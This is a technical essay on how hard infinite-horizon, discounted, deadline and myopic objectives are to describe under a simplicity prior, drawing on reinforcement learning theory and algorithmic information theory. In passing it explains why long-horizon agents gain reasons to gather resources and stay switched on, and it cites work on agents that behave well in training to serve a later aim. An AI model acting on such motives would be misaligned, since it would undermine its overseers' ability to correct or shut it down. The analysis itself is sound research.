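# Whether infinite-horizon or myopic objectives are simpler to specify

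## Objectives, time horizons and what "simple" means

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its objective is the rule that scores those actions or what comes of them. Every objective has to fix, openly or by default, how much each moment in time counts. Take the goal of making paperclips. Here are three ways to write it:

- Make as many paperclips as possible, with every future moment counting equally.
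- Make as many paperclips as possible before midnight on 31 December.
- Take whichever action makes the most paperclips at this step, whatever happens afterwards.

The version about every future moment is an infinite-horizon objective, meaning that it has no cut-off. It is also undiscounted, so a paperclip made in a thousand years counts as much as one made today. The December version has a deadline. The version about this step is myopic, meaning that it ignores consequences after a short period (here, everything after the present action). English wording doesn't help much in judging which of the three takes the least information to state, because "Make paperclips" is shorter than all of them and a reader could take it to mean any of them.

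Whether infinite-horizon or myopic objectives are simpler affects what kinds of agent to expect. An agent that counts paperclips over the whole future has a reason to build factories, stockpile steel and stay switched on, because all of these lead to more paperclips later. An agent with a deadline has the same reason until the deadline gets close. An agent that scores only its present action gets no such reason from its objective. A simplicity prior treats goals with shorter descriptions as more likely. Under that assumption, the horizon with the shortest description is also the most likely one, other things equal, so its length affects how likely an agent is to have a reason to gather resources and stay switched on.

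### Rewards, discounting and episodes

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on its actions. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines the terms in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. For the paperclip maker, the reward could be the number of paperclips finished in that step. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action.

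Utility is broader than reward. A utility function can score a whole history by any rule, and adding up the rewards along the way is one such rule. Murphy (2024), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning*, treats picking the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards as a case of maximising expected utility.

Time enters through the adding up. Write r0 for the reward from the present action, r1 for the reward one step later, and so on. The discounted total is

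r0 + gamma × r1 + gamma² × r2 + gamma³ × r3 + …

where gamma, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by gamma once more. The table scores four streams of paperclips at three values of gamma.

| Paperclips received | gamma = 0 | gamma = 0.9 | gamma = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 now, then none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 per step for ten steps | 1 | 6.51 | 10 |
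| none for ten steps, then 20 at once | 0 | 6.97 | 20 |
| 1 per step without end | 1 | 10 | no finite total |

At gamma = 0 only the present reward counts, so the agent would rather have one paperclip now than twenty later. Sutton and Barto, and Murphy, call this case "myopic". At gamma = 0.9 waiting for the twenty is slightly better than collecting ten steadily, and at gamma = 1 it is twice as good. The closer gamma gets to 1, the more an agent will give up now for a bigger payoff later.

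The bottom row follows from the formula 1/(1 − gamma), which is the discounted sum of a constant reward of 1 per step. The sum is 10 at gamma = 0.9 and grows without limit as gamma approaches 1, which is why Sutton and Barto introduce discounting for tasks that never end. The same formula gives a rough effective horizon, the number of steps ahead that a discounted objective effectively covers. Murphy interprets 1 − gamma as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a gamma of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. A discounted objective has no cut-off either, since it gives every future step some weight, though very little to most of them. At gamma = 0.9, a paperclip a hundred steps away has a weight of about 0.00003.

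An episode is a bounded stretch of interaction over which a learning system's rewards are added up, such as one play of a game or one trip through a maze. The environment then resets and a new episode begins. Because each episode has a finite number of rewards, their sum stays finite even when the discount factor, gamma, is 1.

Whether a task has episodes is partly the designer's choice. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a cart that moves along a track to keep a hinged pole from falling over. The designer can make each attempt an episode, with a reward of +1 for every step that the pole stays up, or treat the task as endless, discount future rewards, and give −1 for each fall. Both versions reward keeping the pole up for as long as possible, but only the episodic version stops counting rewards when the pole falls.

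Episodes are part of the training set-up, so a trained agent's own goal doesn't necessarily end when the episode does. A beyond-episode goal is one that gives weight to consequences after the current episode ends. An agent could in principle learn one from training that never scored anything that happened after the episode ended.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

"Takes the least information" has an exact meaning in algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. The description length of an object x, written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs x in a fixed programming language. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of sending someone the first ten billion digits of pi. Sending each digit separately, at four bits each,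 takes 40 billion bits. The sender could instead send a single line containing a short program that computes pi from an infinite series and the number of digits wanted.

Goals fit this scheme if they are written as programs that take a history or an action and return a score. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) does this for utility functions, defining a function's complexity as the number of bits needed to specify it on a given machine.

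No program can compute K(x) for every x. Bédard proves this by contradiction, because such a program would make it possible to find, with a short program, an object that has no short program. Counting the bits in one program for a goal gives only an upper bound on K, since a shorter program may exist. Claims that one goal is simpler than another therefore usually compare the shortest programs anyone has thought of.

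The simplicity prior turns lengths into probabilities by giving x a weight of about 2^(−K(x)). The idea goes back to Solomonoff. Feed a computer random bits, as if by tossing a coin, and the chance of hitting on a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n). For the weights to add up to no more than 1, each program has to mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. (K here is the version of description length with that rule built in.)

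Each extra bit in a goal's description halves its weight under the prior, so ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. If the prior is the right one to use, a single added clause about time could matter a lot when comparing goals.

### Why the choice of language matters

All of this depends on the programming language, and the standard reassurance is the invariance theorem. For any two languages A and B that can simulate every other language with a fixed increase in program length, there is a constant c such that the values of K(x) in A and B differ by at most c for every object x. Putting an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of the shortest program for x in B gives a program for x in A that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is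 Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, therefore read the constant as the length of a program, in a language such as LISP, that interprets the other language.

The constant hardly matters for a long object. Kolmogorov's example was the text of *War and Peace*, for which he expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That difference is tiny compared with the length of the novel. But the constant could determine which of three paperclip goals is simplest if they differ by only one clause, perhaps a handful of bits.

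Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, collect estimates of how large the constant is. Leonid Levin, who developed much of the theory, pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, as in the simplicity prior, and that only a constant of some tens of bits is then acceptable in practice. He hoped that a well-chosen language would achieve this. John Tromp later built a very compact language in which the universal program takes 425 bits, but even in that language, the constant he proved for a basic theorem about pairs of objects is 1,876 bits. Bauwens and colleagues suggest something like 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on the size of old interpreters, which sometimes fitted into a few kilobytes, though they call this a rough analogy.

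If the constant is even a hundred bits, the theorem doesn't determine which paperclip goal has the shortest description. To see why, suppose we modify any suitable language so that the program "0" outputs the myopic paperclip goal, and a "1" followed by any old program runs that program as before. The new language is as general as the old one, and no description grows by more than one bit. But the myopic goal now has a one-bit description, and no goal has a shorter one. Assigning "0" to the endless goal instead reverses the ranking. Bauwens and colleagues use similar constructions to make the constants in particular theorems small.

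Nobody has managed to define a "natural" language here, although it may be true that a rigged language is unnatural and that natural ones would mostly agree. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) discusses the proposal to accept only languages that have a short interpreter on some reference machine, and objects that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. The same work contrasts predicting with acting. Changing the language of an ideal predictor with a simplicity prior adds at most a constant number of errors. AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines such a prior over environments with planning, has no such guarantee, and a bad choice of language can have drastic consequences.

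In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report that examines simplicity arguments about the goals of trained AI systems, Carlsmith grants that different measures of simplicity often give similar results. But he declines to assume that they reflect an objective simplicity, and is unsure when the constant difference between languages can safely be ignored. That caution seems right for time horizons. A five-bit advantage is meaningful only relative to the language used to measure it, and it deserves more trust if it also appears in languages designed without this question in mind.

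### Three senses of simplicity

Even within a fixed language, people can mean different things when they call a goal simple. Some call a hypothesis simple just because it is probable to begin with, which Carlsmith labels "trivial simplicity". This sense can't support an argument that a goal is probable because it is simple, since the argument would be circular. Three other senses have real content.

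The most literal meaning is the length of the goal written alone, K(goal). The program starts from nothing, so it has to define what a paperclip is, what counts as making one, and how to tell one time from another. The paperclip part probably takes up nearly all of the text, but all three versions share it, so they differ only in the length of the time clause, including any text needed to define what a date is or which moment is "now".

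Another measure of a goal's simplicity is its length given a good world model, the part of an agent that represents how the world works and predicts what will happen. This corresponds to conditional complexity in algorithmic information theory, written K(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. A capable agent's world model will already contain the concepts of paperclips, calendars and clocks, so its goal needs only a pointer, the information that picks out a concept in the model and makes it the target. Carlsmith argues that this is the relevant length for advanced systems, and doubts that it varies much between goals. If the model holds 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, then 50 bits are enough to give each one its own label, however intricate the concept. Some labels could be shorter than others, but we would need to know how the model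 stores its concepts to say which.

The remaining sense, which Carlsmith calls "parameter simplicity", concerns neural networks directly. It measures roughly how many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) a network uses to encode something. This avoids having to rewrite the network's workings in some arbitrary language, and parameters are a resource the network has in limited supply. But this sense is also vaguer, since how to count the parameters is an open question.

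A difference of 50 bits can look huge in one of these senses and tiny in another. In a simplicity prior, 50 extra bits make a goal about 10^15 times less likely. Carlsmith allots one parameter to each bit, so the same 50 bits take up one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. The first figure is a ratio of probabilities, while the second is a share of the network's parameters. The definitions alone don't let us convert one into the other; we would also need evidence about whether and how strongly training favours simplicity.

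The ranking of time horizons could also change with the measure of simplicity. A deadline in December takes a lot of code to specify in a program that must first define the calendar, but may take little more than a label in an agent that already tracks the date. Counting parameters could change the ranking again. Carlsmith raises the possibility that an agent which behaves well in training to serve a later aim needs extra parameters for the reasoning that connects the two. If so, a long-horizon goal could have the shortest description and still not require the fewest parameters.

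## What each kind of time horizon has to encode

We can write any objective that adds up rewards as a rule for weighting them. The agent multiplies each reward a plan would bring by a weight and picks the plan with the highest total. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this form and lets a weight depend both on when the agent is choosing and on when the reward arrives. The six objectives in the table differ only in their weights. In the table, r0, r1 and so on are the same rewards as before, and a "clock" is a reading of the date or the elapsed time that the agent needs to tell which action is best.

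| Objective | What it adds up | Number | Unit | Starting point | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted sum | r0 + r1 + r2 + … | no | no | no | no |
| Geometric discount | r0 + gamma × r1 + gamma² × r2 + … | gamma | yes | no | no |
| Fixed deadline | r0 + r1 + … up to date m | m | yes | the date that counts as zero | yes |
| Sliding horizon | r0 + r1 + … + r(H − 1) | H | yes | now | no |
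| Sum to the end of an episode | r0 + r1 + … up to the episode's last step | if the length is fixed | if the length is fixed | if the length is fixed | if the length is fixed |
| Present step only | r0 | no | the length of a step | now | no |

The undiscounted sum needs none of the four. A total of paperclips is the same whether we count them by the second or by the year, so there is no unit to state. There is no starting point either, because past rewards are the same for every action still open to the agent, and including them doesn't change the ranking. (Whether the formula is a complete goal is less clear, since the sum can be infinite.)

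A geometric discount needs a value for gamma and a unit of time. A gamma of 0.95 gives a two-second horizon if each step is a tenth of a second, but a twenty-year horizon if each step is a year. The discount doesn't need a particular start date, because counting delays from 1900 instead of from today multiplies every weight by the same constant, which leaves the best plan unchanged.

An objective with a fixed deadline has to encode the most information. For the number m to determine a date, the objective must also specify what m counts and when the count starts. The agent must then know today's date to work out how much time is left. Lattimore and Hutter call this "fixed lifetime" discounting and point out that the designer must know the agent's lifetime beforehand.

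An agent with a sliding horizon always cares about the next H steps, so it has to measure delays from the present but doesn't have to know the date. Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead work roughly like this.

How much an episodic objective has to encode depends on what ends the episode. If an event ends it, such as a pole falling over, the objective needs a pointer to that event but no number. If the episode has a fixed length, the objective is a deadline counted from the episode's first step.

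The last row is a sliding horizon with H = 1, or a geometric discount with gamma = 0. It has no free parameter, but it depends on the length of a step. An agent that acts every millisecond would have a very different goal from one that acts once a day, even under the same formula.

### Time consistency

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Their preference reverses even though nothing unexpected has happened, because the weights on the two payments change by different proportions as the payments get closer. An objective is time-consistent if it never produces this kind of reversal.

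In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz worked out when a person will stick to a plan they are free to revise. The person has a fixed stock of goods to use up over some period and makes the best plan today. Suppose the weight on each date depends only on how far away the date is. In 1956, the person divides goods between 1957 and 1958 according to the ratio of the two-year weight to the one-year weight. In 1957, the division depends instead on the ratio of the one-year weight to the present weight. The person sticks to the plan only if the two ratios are equal. This must hold for every pair of neighbouring years, so each extra year of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor. Strotz showed that this rule, called geometric discounting, is the only discount based on delay alone that keeps plans consistent.

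The undiscounted sum passes the same test with a factor of 1. The present-step objective formally fails it, because it gives tomorrow no weight today but full weight once tomorrow arrives. But an agent with this objective is indifferent today between all plans for tomorrow, so its later choice can't contradict an earlier preference.

Strotz distinguished a reward's delay from its calendar date. Someone might look forward to champagne on 26 September because the day is near, or because it is their birthday. The weight they give the champagne will change as the day approaches only if that weight depends on nearness. Many later economists nevertheless took Strotz's result to mean that a consistent agent must discount geometrically.

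Lattimore and Hutter give the general condition for an agent whose weights may change with its age. The agent is time-consistent exactly when its weights at every later age are a constant multiple of the weights it had for the same dates at the start. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant doesn't alter any choice, so a consistent agent effectively has one fixed list of weights for all dates. The list can have almost any shape. A fixed deadline, which is a list of ones followed by zeros, meets the condition, and so does a weight of roughly 1/t² on the t-th step of the agent's life. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) shows that with the 1/t² weights, the agent's effective horizon grows in proportion to its age, much as a person of k years might plan for about the next k years.

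In continuous time, Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, reaches the matching condition, and gives the example of someone who always values consumption in summer above consumption in winter. This person isn't discounting geometrically, but never reverses a plan. Drouhin also reports a result by the economist Yoram Halevy that makes the options easier to sort. It concerns the following properties:

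- Consistency: the choice between two dated rewards doesn't depend on when the agent makes it.
- Stationarity: at a given moment, delaying both rewards by the same amount doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
- Time invariance: delaying both rewards and the moment of choice by the same amount doesn't change the preference either.

Any two of these properties imply the third. A fixed deadline has only consistency and a sliding horizon has only time invariance, while geometric discounting and the undiscounted sum have all three. So an objective that never refers to a date and never leads to a reversed plan must belong to the geometric family (including gamma = 1). Within that family, the objective can leave out the discount only when gamma = 1.

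### A sliding horizon that never pays

Lattimore and Hutter show how badly a sliding horizon can go wrong. An agent can collect a reward once, at any step, and collecting it at step n yields n/(n + 1). The agent counts only rewards at the current step and the next one (H = 2). Waiting one more step always yields a larger reward, so the agent keeps waiting and never collects anything.

| Step | Reward for cashing in now | Reward for cashing in at the next step | The agent's plan |
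|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | wait, then cash in at step 2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | wait, then cash in at step 3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | wait, then cash in at step 4 |

At step 1, the agent plans to take the 2/3. At step 2, its window has moved to include the 3/4, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and gets nothing, although each of its plans included a reward.

A geometric agent with gamma = 0.9 values cashing in at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832. It plans for step 3, still wants step 3 when it gets there, and receives 3/4. An agent with a deadline after step 10 waits until step 10 and receives 10/11. (An undiscounted agent has no best step at which to stop, which is a separate problem.)

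Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, observed a similar reversal in simulation. Their agent knew its environment perfectly and could either take a reward of 4 at any step or wait six steps for 1,000. They compared the action it took at each step with the one it had planned a step earlier. With geometric discounting, they found no mismatches at any gamma from 0.1 to 1. They also tried hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/delay. At one setting, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward now and wait for the large one from the next step on. It therefore took the small reward every time and finished 200 steps with 792 points, while the patient policy earns 33,000. All the other hyperbolic settings they tried gave either a steadily patient or a steadily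 impatient agent, so an inconsistent discount doesn't always produce visible reversals.

Lattimore and Hutter note that serious reversals seem rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games reward endless waiting. They also prove that an agent whose weights change only slightly from step to step loses little by its own standards, so cutting off a geometric discount far enough ahead does almost no harm.

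An agent that knows it will change its mind has further options. Strotz describes a person who prevents the later self from deviating, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, and another who picks the best plan that the later self will follow. Lattimore and Hutter treat the second strategy as a game between the agent's successive selves. In the cashing-in example with H = 2, the game's two stable solutions are to cash in at odd steps, which yields 1/2, or at even steps, which yields 2/3. So the formula for a sliding horizon is short, but it doesn't fully determine what the agent will do. Someone also has to specify whether the agent foresees its own reversals and, if it does, which solution it follows.

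### Time limits and the time remaining

Fixed deadlines keep plans consistent, but they make the best action depend on how much time is left. The best action can therefore differ between two moments that are otherwise identical.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a task called the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in a safe place where staying put earns nothing. At any step it can jump, which earns 1 point but lands it in a trap where it loses 1 point at every step from then on. In a ten-step episode, jumping at step 1 gives a total of −8, jumping at step 9 gives 0, and jumping at step 10 gives 1, so the best policy is to stay for nine steps and then jump. An agent with no information about time can't follow this policy, since the safe place looks the same at step 10 as at step 1. If it always makes the same choice there,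 it must either jump at once or never jump, and never jumping is better.

Pardo and colleagues describe a world with a limit of T steps as a stack of T copies of the same world, one for each amount of time remaining. Every action moves the agent to the next copy. An agent that can't tell the copies apart will confuse situations that have different prospects. Pardo and colleagues solve this by giving the agent the time remaining as an extra input. If the limit never varies, the time elapsed would work just as well, and the agent could count that itself.

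Pardo and colleagues tested the remedy on 19 simulated control tasks with a standard learning algorithm. It improved performance on several of them, most clearly at gamma = 1, where the version without time information often became unstable. The time-aware agents also learned to exploit the time limit. A one-legged robot with 300 time steps to cover as much ground as possible learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which the researchers call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued, but nothing after the limit affected its score.

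Agents without a clock still often do reasonably well. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the time limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, or that another observation, such as the distance covered, may indicate the time. A small gamma also helps, because the end of the episode then matters little until it is close.

For open-ended tasks, Pardo and colleagues still cut training into short episodes, but whenever time ran out they added an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. After training in 200-step episodes, the one-legged robot hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Both kinds of training had a time limit, but it affected the final policy only when the learning rule treated it as the end of all reward.

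Geometric discounting avoids the dependence on time remaining. Murphy interprets 1 − gamma as the chance that everything ends at the next step. This chance is the same however long the agent has been running, so the agent can't infer from elapsed time how much is left. If the environment's rules don't change with time, an agent that discounts geometrically can do just as well with a policy that ignores the date. With a deadline, the policy has to use a clock unless the best action happens to be the same throughout.

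### Counting the bits

A century contains about 3.16 billion seconds, so specifying a deadline to the second within a given century takes log2 of that number, or about 32 bits. This assumes the program is already set up to read its input as a second in that century. Less precise deadlines take fewer bits.

| Deadline within a given century | Number of choices | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| end of a particular year | 100 | 6.6 |
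| end of a particular day | 36,525 | 15.2 |
| a particular minute | 52.6 million | 25.6 |
| a particular second | 3.16 billion | 31.6 |

A deadline at midnight on 31 December belongs in the first row because it is the end of a year, so only the year has to be specified. These figures exclude the information needed to define the calendar or the second as a unit of time.

If the length of the number isn't fixed in advance, the encoding has to show where the number ends. Bédard's code for whole numbers does this by writing the number in binary without its leading 1 and putting the count of remaining digits in front. If that count is L, the codeword takes L + 2 × log2(L) + 1 bits, with the logarithm rounded down. For a second near the end of the century, L is 31 and the total is 40 bits. A similar code in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* takes about 43. Marking the end therefore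 adds roughly ten bits for a horizon of this size, and only a few more than that for a much larger one.

Codes like these use more bits for larger numbers, but K(H), the length of the shortest program for the horizon H, depends much more on how arbitrary the number is. For example, a horizon of 2^(2^16) seconds is effectively endless, since the universe is only about 2^59 seconds old. Writing that number out in binary takes 65,537 bits, but a program can instead store the number 16, which takes 9 bits in Bédard's code, and then raise 2 to a power twice. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) states that applying any fixed algorithm to x adds at most a constant to the length of its shortest description. The constant depends on the language, but in a language with a short instruction for taking powers, the description of 2^(2^16) will be shorter than that of an arbitrary second in the present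 century.

Another reason discount factors take little information to encode is that they don't need to be exact. A discounted objective has no sharp cutoff, so the length of its effective horizon depends on the definition. At gamma = 0.9, the usual formula 1/(1 − gamma) gives 10 steps. Hutter's definition, the delay after which no more than half of the total weight remains, gives 7. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, let the user choose how much of the weight to neglect, and neglecting 1% gives 44. Because these lengths differ so much, there is little point in specifying an effective horizon to better than a factor of two.

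Choosing a time horizon from the 61 powers of two between 2^0 and 2^60 seconds takes log2(61), or about 6 bits. These horizons range from one second to about 37 billion years. If a step lasts one second, the matching discount factors are gamma = 1 − 2^(−n) for n from 0 to 60, where n = 0 gives gamma = 0, the present-step objective. So 6 bits cover almost any discount a designer might want, provided the unit is already fixed. A very precise gamma, such as 0.9137, would take more bits but hardly change what the agent does.

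Deadlines and sliding horizons can also be rounded to save bits. "Stop after 2^n seconds" needs about 6 bits too. At equal precision the numbers take the same number of bits, so comparing a rough discount at 6 bits with an exact deadline at 32 would exaggerate how much simpler discounting is. The descriptions differ because the deadline also needs a starting point and a way to use the clock.

Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a goal's weight, so these lengths can be converted into odds. If the only addition to an unlimited goal is a 6-bit choice of horizon, any particular choice is about 61 times less likely than the unlimited version. A particular day in the century is about 37,000 times less likely, and a particular second is about 3 billion times less likely, or about a trillion times with the 40-bit codeword. These odds are for one exact horizon and don't measure how likely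 a goal is to have a finite horizon.

### All the deadlines together

To find that out, we have to add up the weights of every possible deadline. The following derivation applies known results about numbers to goals. Take a goal g, such as making paperclips, and suppose that the version with deadline H consists of a program for g, an instruction of a bits for stopping the count, and a program for H. Its weight under the prior is

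2^(−K(g)) × 2^(−a) × 2^(−K(H))

Only the last factor depends on H. Because no program is a prefix of another, Kraft's inequality implies that the weights 2^(−K(H)) sum to at most 1 over all H. If the unlimited version is g with nothing added, the total weight of all the deadline versions is at most 2^(−a) times the weight of the unlimited one.

We can drop the assumption that the program comes in three separate parts. Bédard proves that for any y, the sum of 2^(−K(x,y)) over all x is at most c × 2^(−K(y)), where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both x and y, and c is a constant. Let y be the goal and x the deadline. Adding a fixed amount of code turns a program that outputs this pair into one that outputs the goal with its deadline, or the reverse. So the combined weight of all explicit-deadline versions of a goal is at most a constant times the weight of its unlimited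 version. The same argument covers any family of objectives that differ only in one number, including sliding horizons and discounts with a describable gamma.

The constant depends on the language, and the proof doesn't show that it is less than 1. The deadline versions together also can't weigh less than some fixed fraction of the unlimited version, because at least one deadline has a short description. The 32 bits needed to specify a particular second no longer affect the comparison.

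In Bédard's code, the weights of the codewords for all whole numbers from 2 upwards add up to exactly 1. Suppose the stopping instruction takes five bits. A deadline at a particular second near the end of the century then weighs 2^(−45) as much as the unlimited goal, or about one part in 35 trillion, while all the deadlines together weigh 1/32 as much. If the language also required a five-bit instruction to say "for ever", the deadlines together would weigh the same as the unlimited goal. The odds for deadlines as a class therefore depend on the difference in length between the stopping instruction and whatever the unlimited goal needs in its place. A difference of a few bits can easily change sign from one language to another.

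### How distant a required deadline can be

A second derivation covers the case where every goal must have a deadline, perhaps because a designer insists on one. It shows that the prior's weight on a deadline falls extremely slowly as the deadline gets later, so remote deadlines are not negligible.

Let the tail at N be the total weight 2^(−K(H)) of all horizons H greater than N. The tail falls more slowly than any computable function that declines steadily to zero. To see why, let f be such a function, for example 1/N, and let N(n) be the first number at which f is below 4^(−n). A program can find N(n) by searching, given only n, which takes about 2 × log2(n) bits plus a constant to specify. N(n) therefore has a weight of at least some constant divided by n². For any N from N(n − 1) up to but not including N(n), f is below 4^(−(n − 1)), while the tail includes N(n) and so is at least that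 constant divided by n². As n grows, f becomes vanishingly small compared with the tail.

This is the counterpart to a known fact about very large numbers. *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) studies the point beyond which all numbers have a combined weight of less than 2^(−n), a quantity that *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) had also defined. As n increases, this point grows faster than any computable function. It is related to the "busy beaver" numbers, the largest outputs that halting programs of a given size can produce. A similar effect limits ideal prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that when a predictor with a simplicity prior watches a fully regular sequence, its confidence in the next symbol approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function, because the pattern might still break at the next round number,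 however long it has lasted.

If 2^(2^17) has a program of fifty bits, the simplicity prior puts at least 2^(−50) of its weight on horizons beyond 2^(2^16), whereas a tail that fell like 1/N would put only 2^(−65,536) there. Bédard's code has a heavy tail even though it gives no special treatment to round numbers. With the second as the unit, it puts 1/32 of its weight on horizons of 2^32 seconds (136 years) or more, and 1/1,024 on horizons of 2^1,024 seconds or more. The shortest possible description of a horizon is at most a constant longer than its description in this code, so the tail of the simplicity prior is at least a fixed fraction of these values.

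A required deadline may therefore be so distant that the agent behaves in practice as if it had none. That doesn't make a distant deadline likely. In the same code, 13/16 of the weight is on horizons of less than 64 seconds, but that cutoff depends on the unit of time. If the unit were a year, the same 13/16 would be on horizons of less than 64 years, which leaves an agent plenty of time to build factories and stockpile steel.

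## Whether an undiscounted endless sum is a complete specification

The undiscounted sum r0 + r1 + r2 + … is a complete goal only if it ranks the options an agent has to choose between. It looks like the shortest way to write down a time horizon because it needs no discount factor, unit of time or starting date, but it can fail to rank options. Suppose one factory makes one paperclip per step for ever and another makes two. Both totals are infinite, so the sum doesn't rank the second factory above the first, even though the second is ahead from the start and its lead keeps growing. Subtracting one total from the other doesn't rank them either, because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

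### Rules for comparing endless streams

The usual repair is to compare the running totals. Take two streams of rewards, x and y, and let D(n) be the lead of x after n steps, meaning its total so far minus that of y. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, lists several rules that economists have used to decide when x is better:

- Overtaking: from some step on, D(n) stays above some fixed positive number.
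- Long-run average: from some step on, D(n)/n stays above some fixed positive number.
- Patient limit: x has the larger discounted sum for every gamma close enough to 1.

The rules agree about the two factories but not about much else.

| Streams compared | Plain sum | Overtaking | Long-run average | Patient limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per step, or 1 per step | both infinite | first | first | first |
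| 100 and then 1 per step, or 1 per step throughout | both infinite | first | no preference | first |
| 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … or 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … | both infinite | no preference | no preference | first |
| 1 and then nothing, or 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | equal | no preference | no preference | first |

The long-run average ignores anything that happens in a finite stretch of time. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that an agent could follow any policy for the first k steps, then switch to the best one, and often have the same average as if it had acted well throughout. Since k could be a billion years, the average seems a poor way to specify the goal of making paperclips. The average may also never settle. If a factory runs for one step, stops for two, runs for four, stops for eight and so on, its average output keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 of its full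 rate.

In the third row the lead alternates between 1 and −1, so neither stream overtakes the other. The patient limit ranks one stream higher, but only because even a tiny discount favours the stream whose reward comes first. It also favours the earlier reward in the last row, where the totals are equal. A looser version of overtaking, which requires only that x never fall behind after some point, has the same bias. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, notes that such a rule ranks receiving one unit now above receiving the same unit spread over all the steps. A goal that relies on overtaking therefore has to specify which version it uses.

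### Hutter's search for a horizon without a parameter

Hutter designed AIXI, his ideal reinforcement learner, to have no adjustable parameters. In the section "The Choice of the Horizon", he describes the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice left in the model and examines ways to remove it.

If the designer knows how long the agent will run, a fixed lifetime is correct. Hutter says designers usually don't know, because people will run an agent longer if its outputs are good. A geometric discount doesn't require a known lifetime, but it introduces an arbitrary time scale of 1/(1 − gamma). Hutter writes that "every damping introduces a time scale." Letting gamma approach 1 brings back the difficulties of the endless sum.

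The discount he favours gives step k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is again the length of the shortest program for the number k. These weights sum to at most 1, so the total stays finite as long as the rewards are bounded. For most k the weight is at most 1/k, and it never falls below a constant divided by k × (log k)². It shrinks so slowly that the agent's effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. Hutter likes this "universal discount" because a designer can make the agent more impatient by scaling down the later rewards.

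A designer doesn't have to choose any number for the universal discount, but it still contains arbitrary detail. Its weights apply to steps counted from the agent's first, so the agent needs a clock. The weights also depend on the programming language, and they are larger for round numbers. A standard code for whole numbers that marks where each number ends takes 29 bits for a typical number near 2^20, but only 9 bits for the number 20. If an instruction to raise 2 to that power takes another 5 bits, a paperclip made at step 1,048,576 counts roughly 33,000 times as much as one made at a typical step nearby. It is hard to see why anyone would want that. No program can compute K for every number, so no program can compute all the weights exactly.

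Hutter's other proposal is to let the lifetime go to infinity. Each finite lifetime m has a best action to take now. If the agent has only finitely many actions, at least one must be best for arbitrarily large values of m, and the agent takes such an action. This rule has no parameter and always yields an action, even when the totals don't converge.

### The agent that never takes its holiday

Hutter then gives an example in which the infinite limit fails completely. An agent that works for s days in a row can afterwards take s² days of holiday, earning 0 for each working day and 1 for each day of holiday. With a finite lifetime, the best plan is to do all the work first and then rest until the end.

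| Lifetime in days | Days of work | Days of holiday |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Splitting the work up would be worse, because an agent that keeps alternating two days of work with four days off spends only two thirds of its time on holiday.

The longer the lifetime, the later the holiday starts. On any given day, working is the best action for every sufficiently long lifetime, so the infinite-limit agent works forever and earns nothing. Hutter calls this "obviously the worst possible behavior" and expects AIXI to do the same once it has learned the holiday rule.

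Comparing whole streams would avoid this particular failure. The agent that alternates two days of work with four days off overtakes the one that never rests. The long-run average does better still, because it gives the highest possible score to a plan in which the share of working days shrinks to zero: work 1 day and rest 1, work 2 and rest 4, work 3 and rest 9, and so on. But the plan would score just as high if the agent wasted its first million years.

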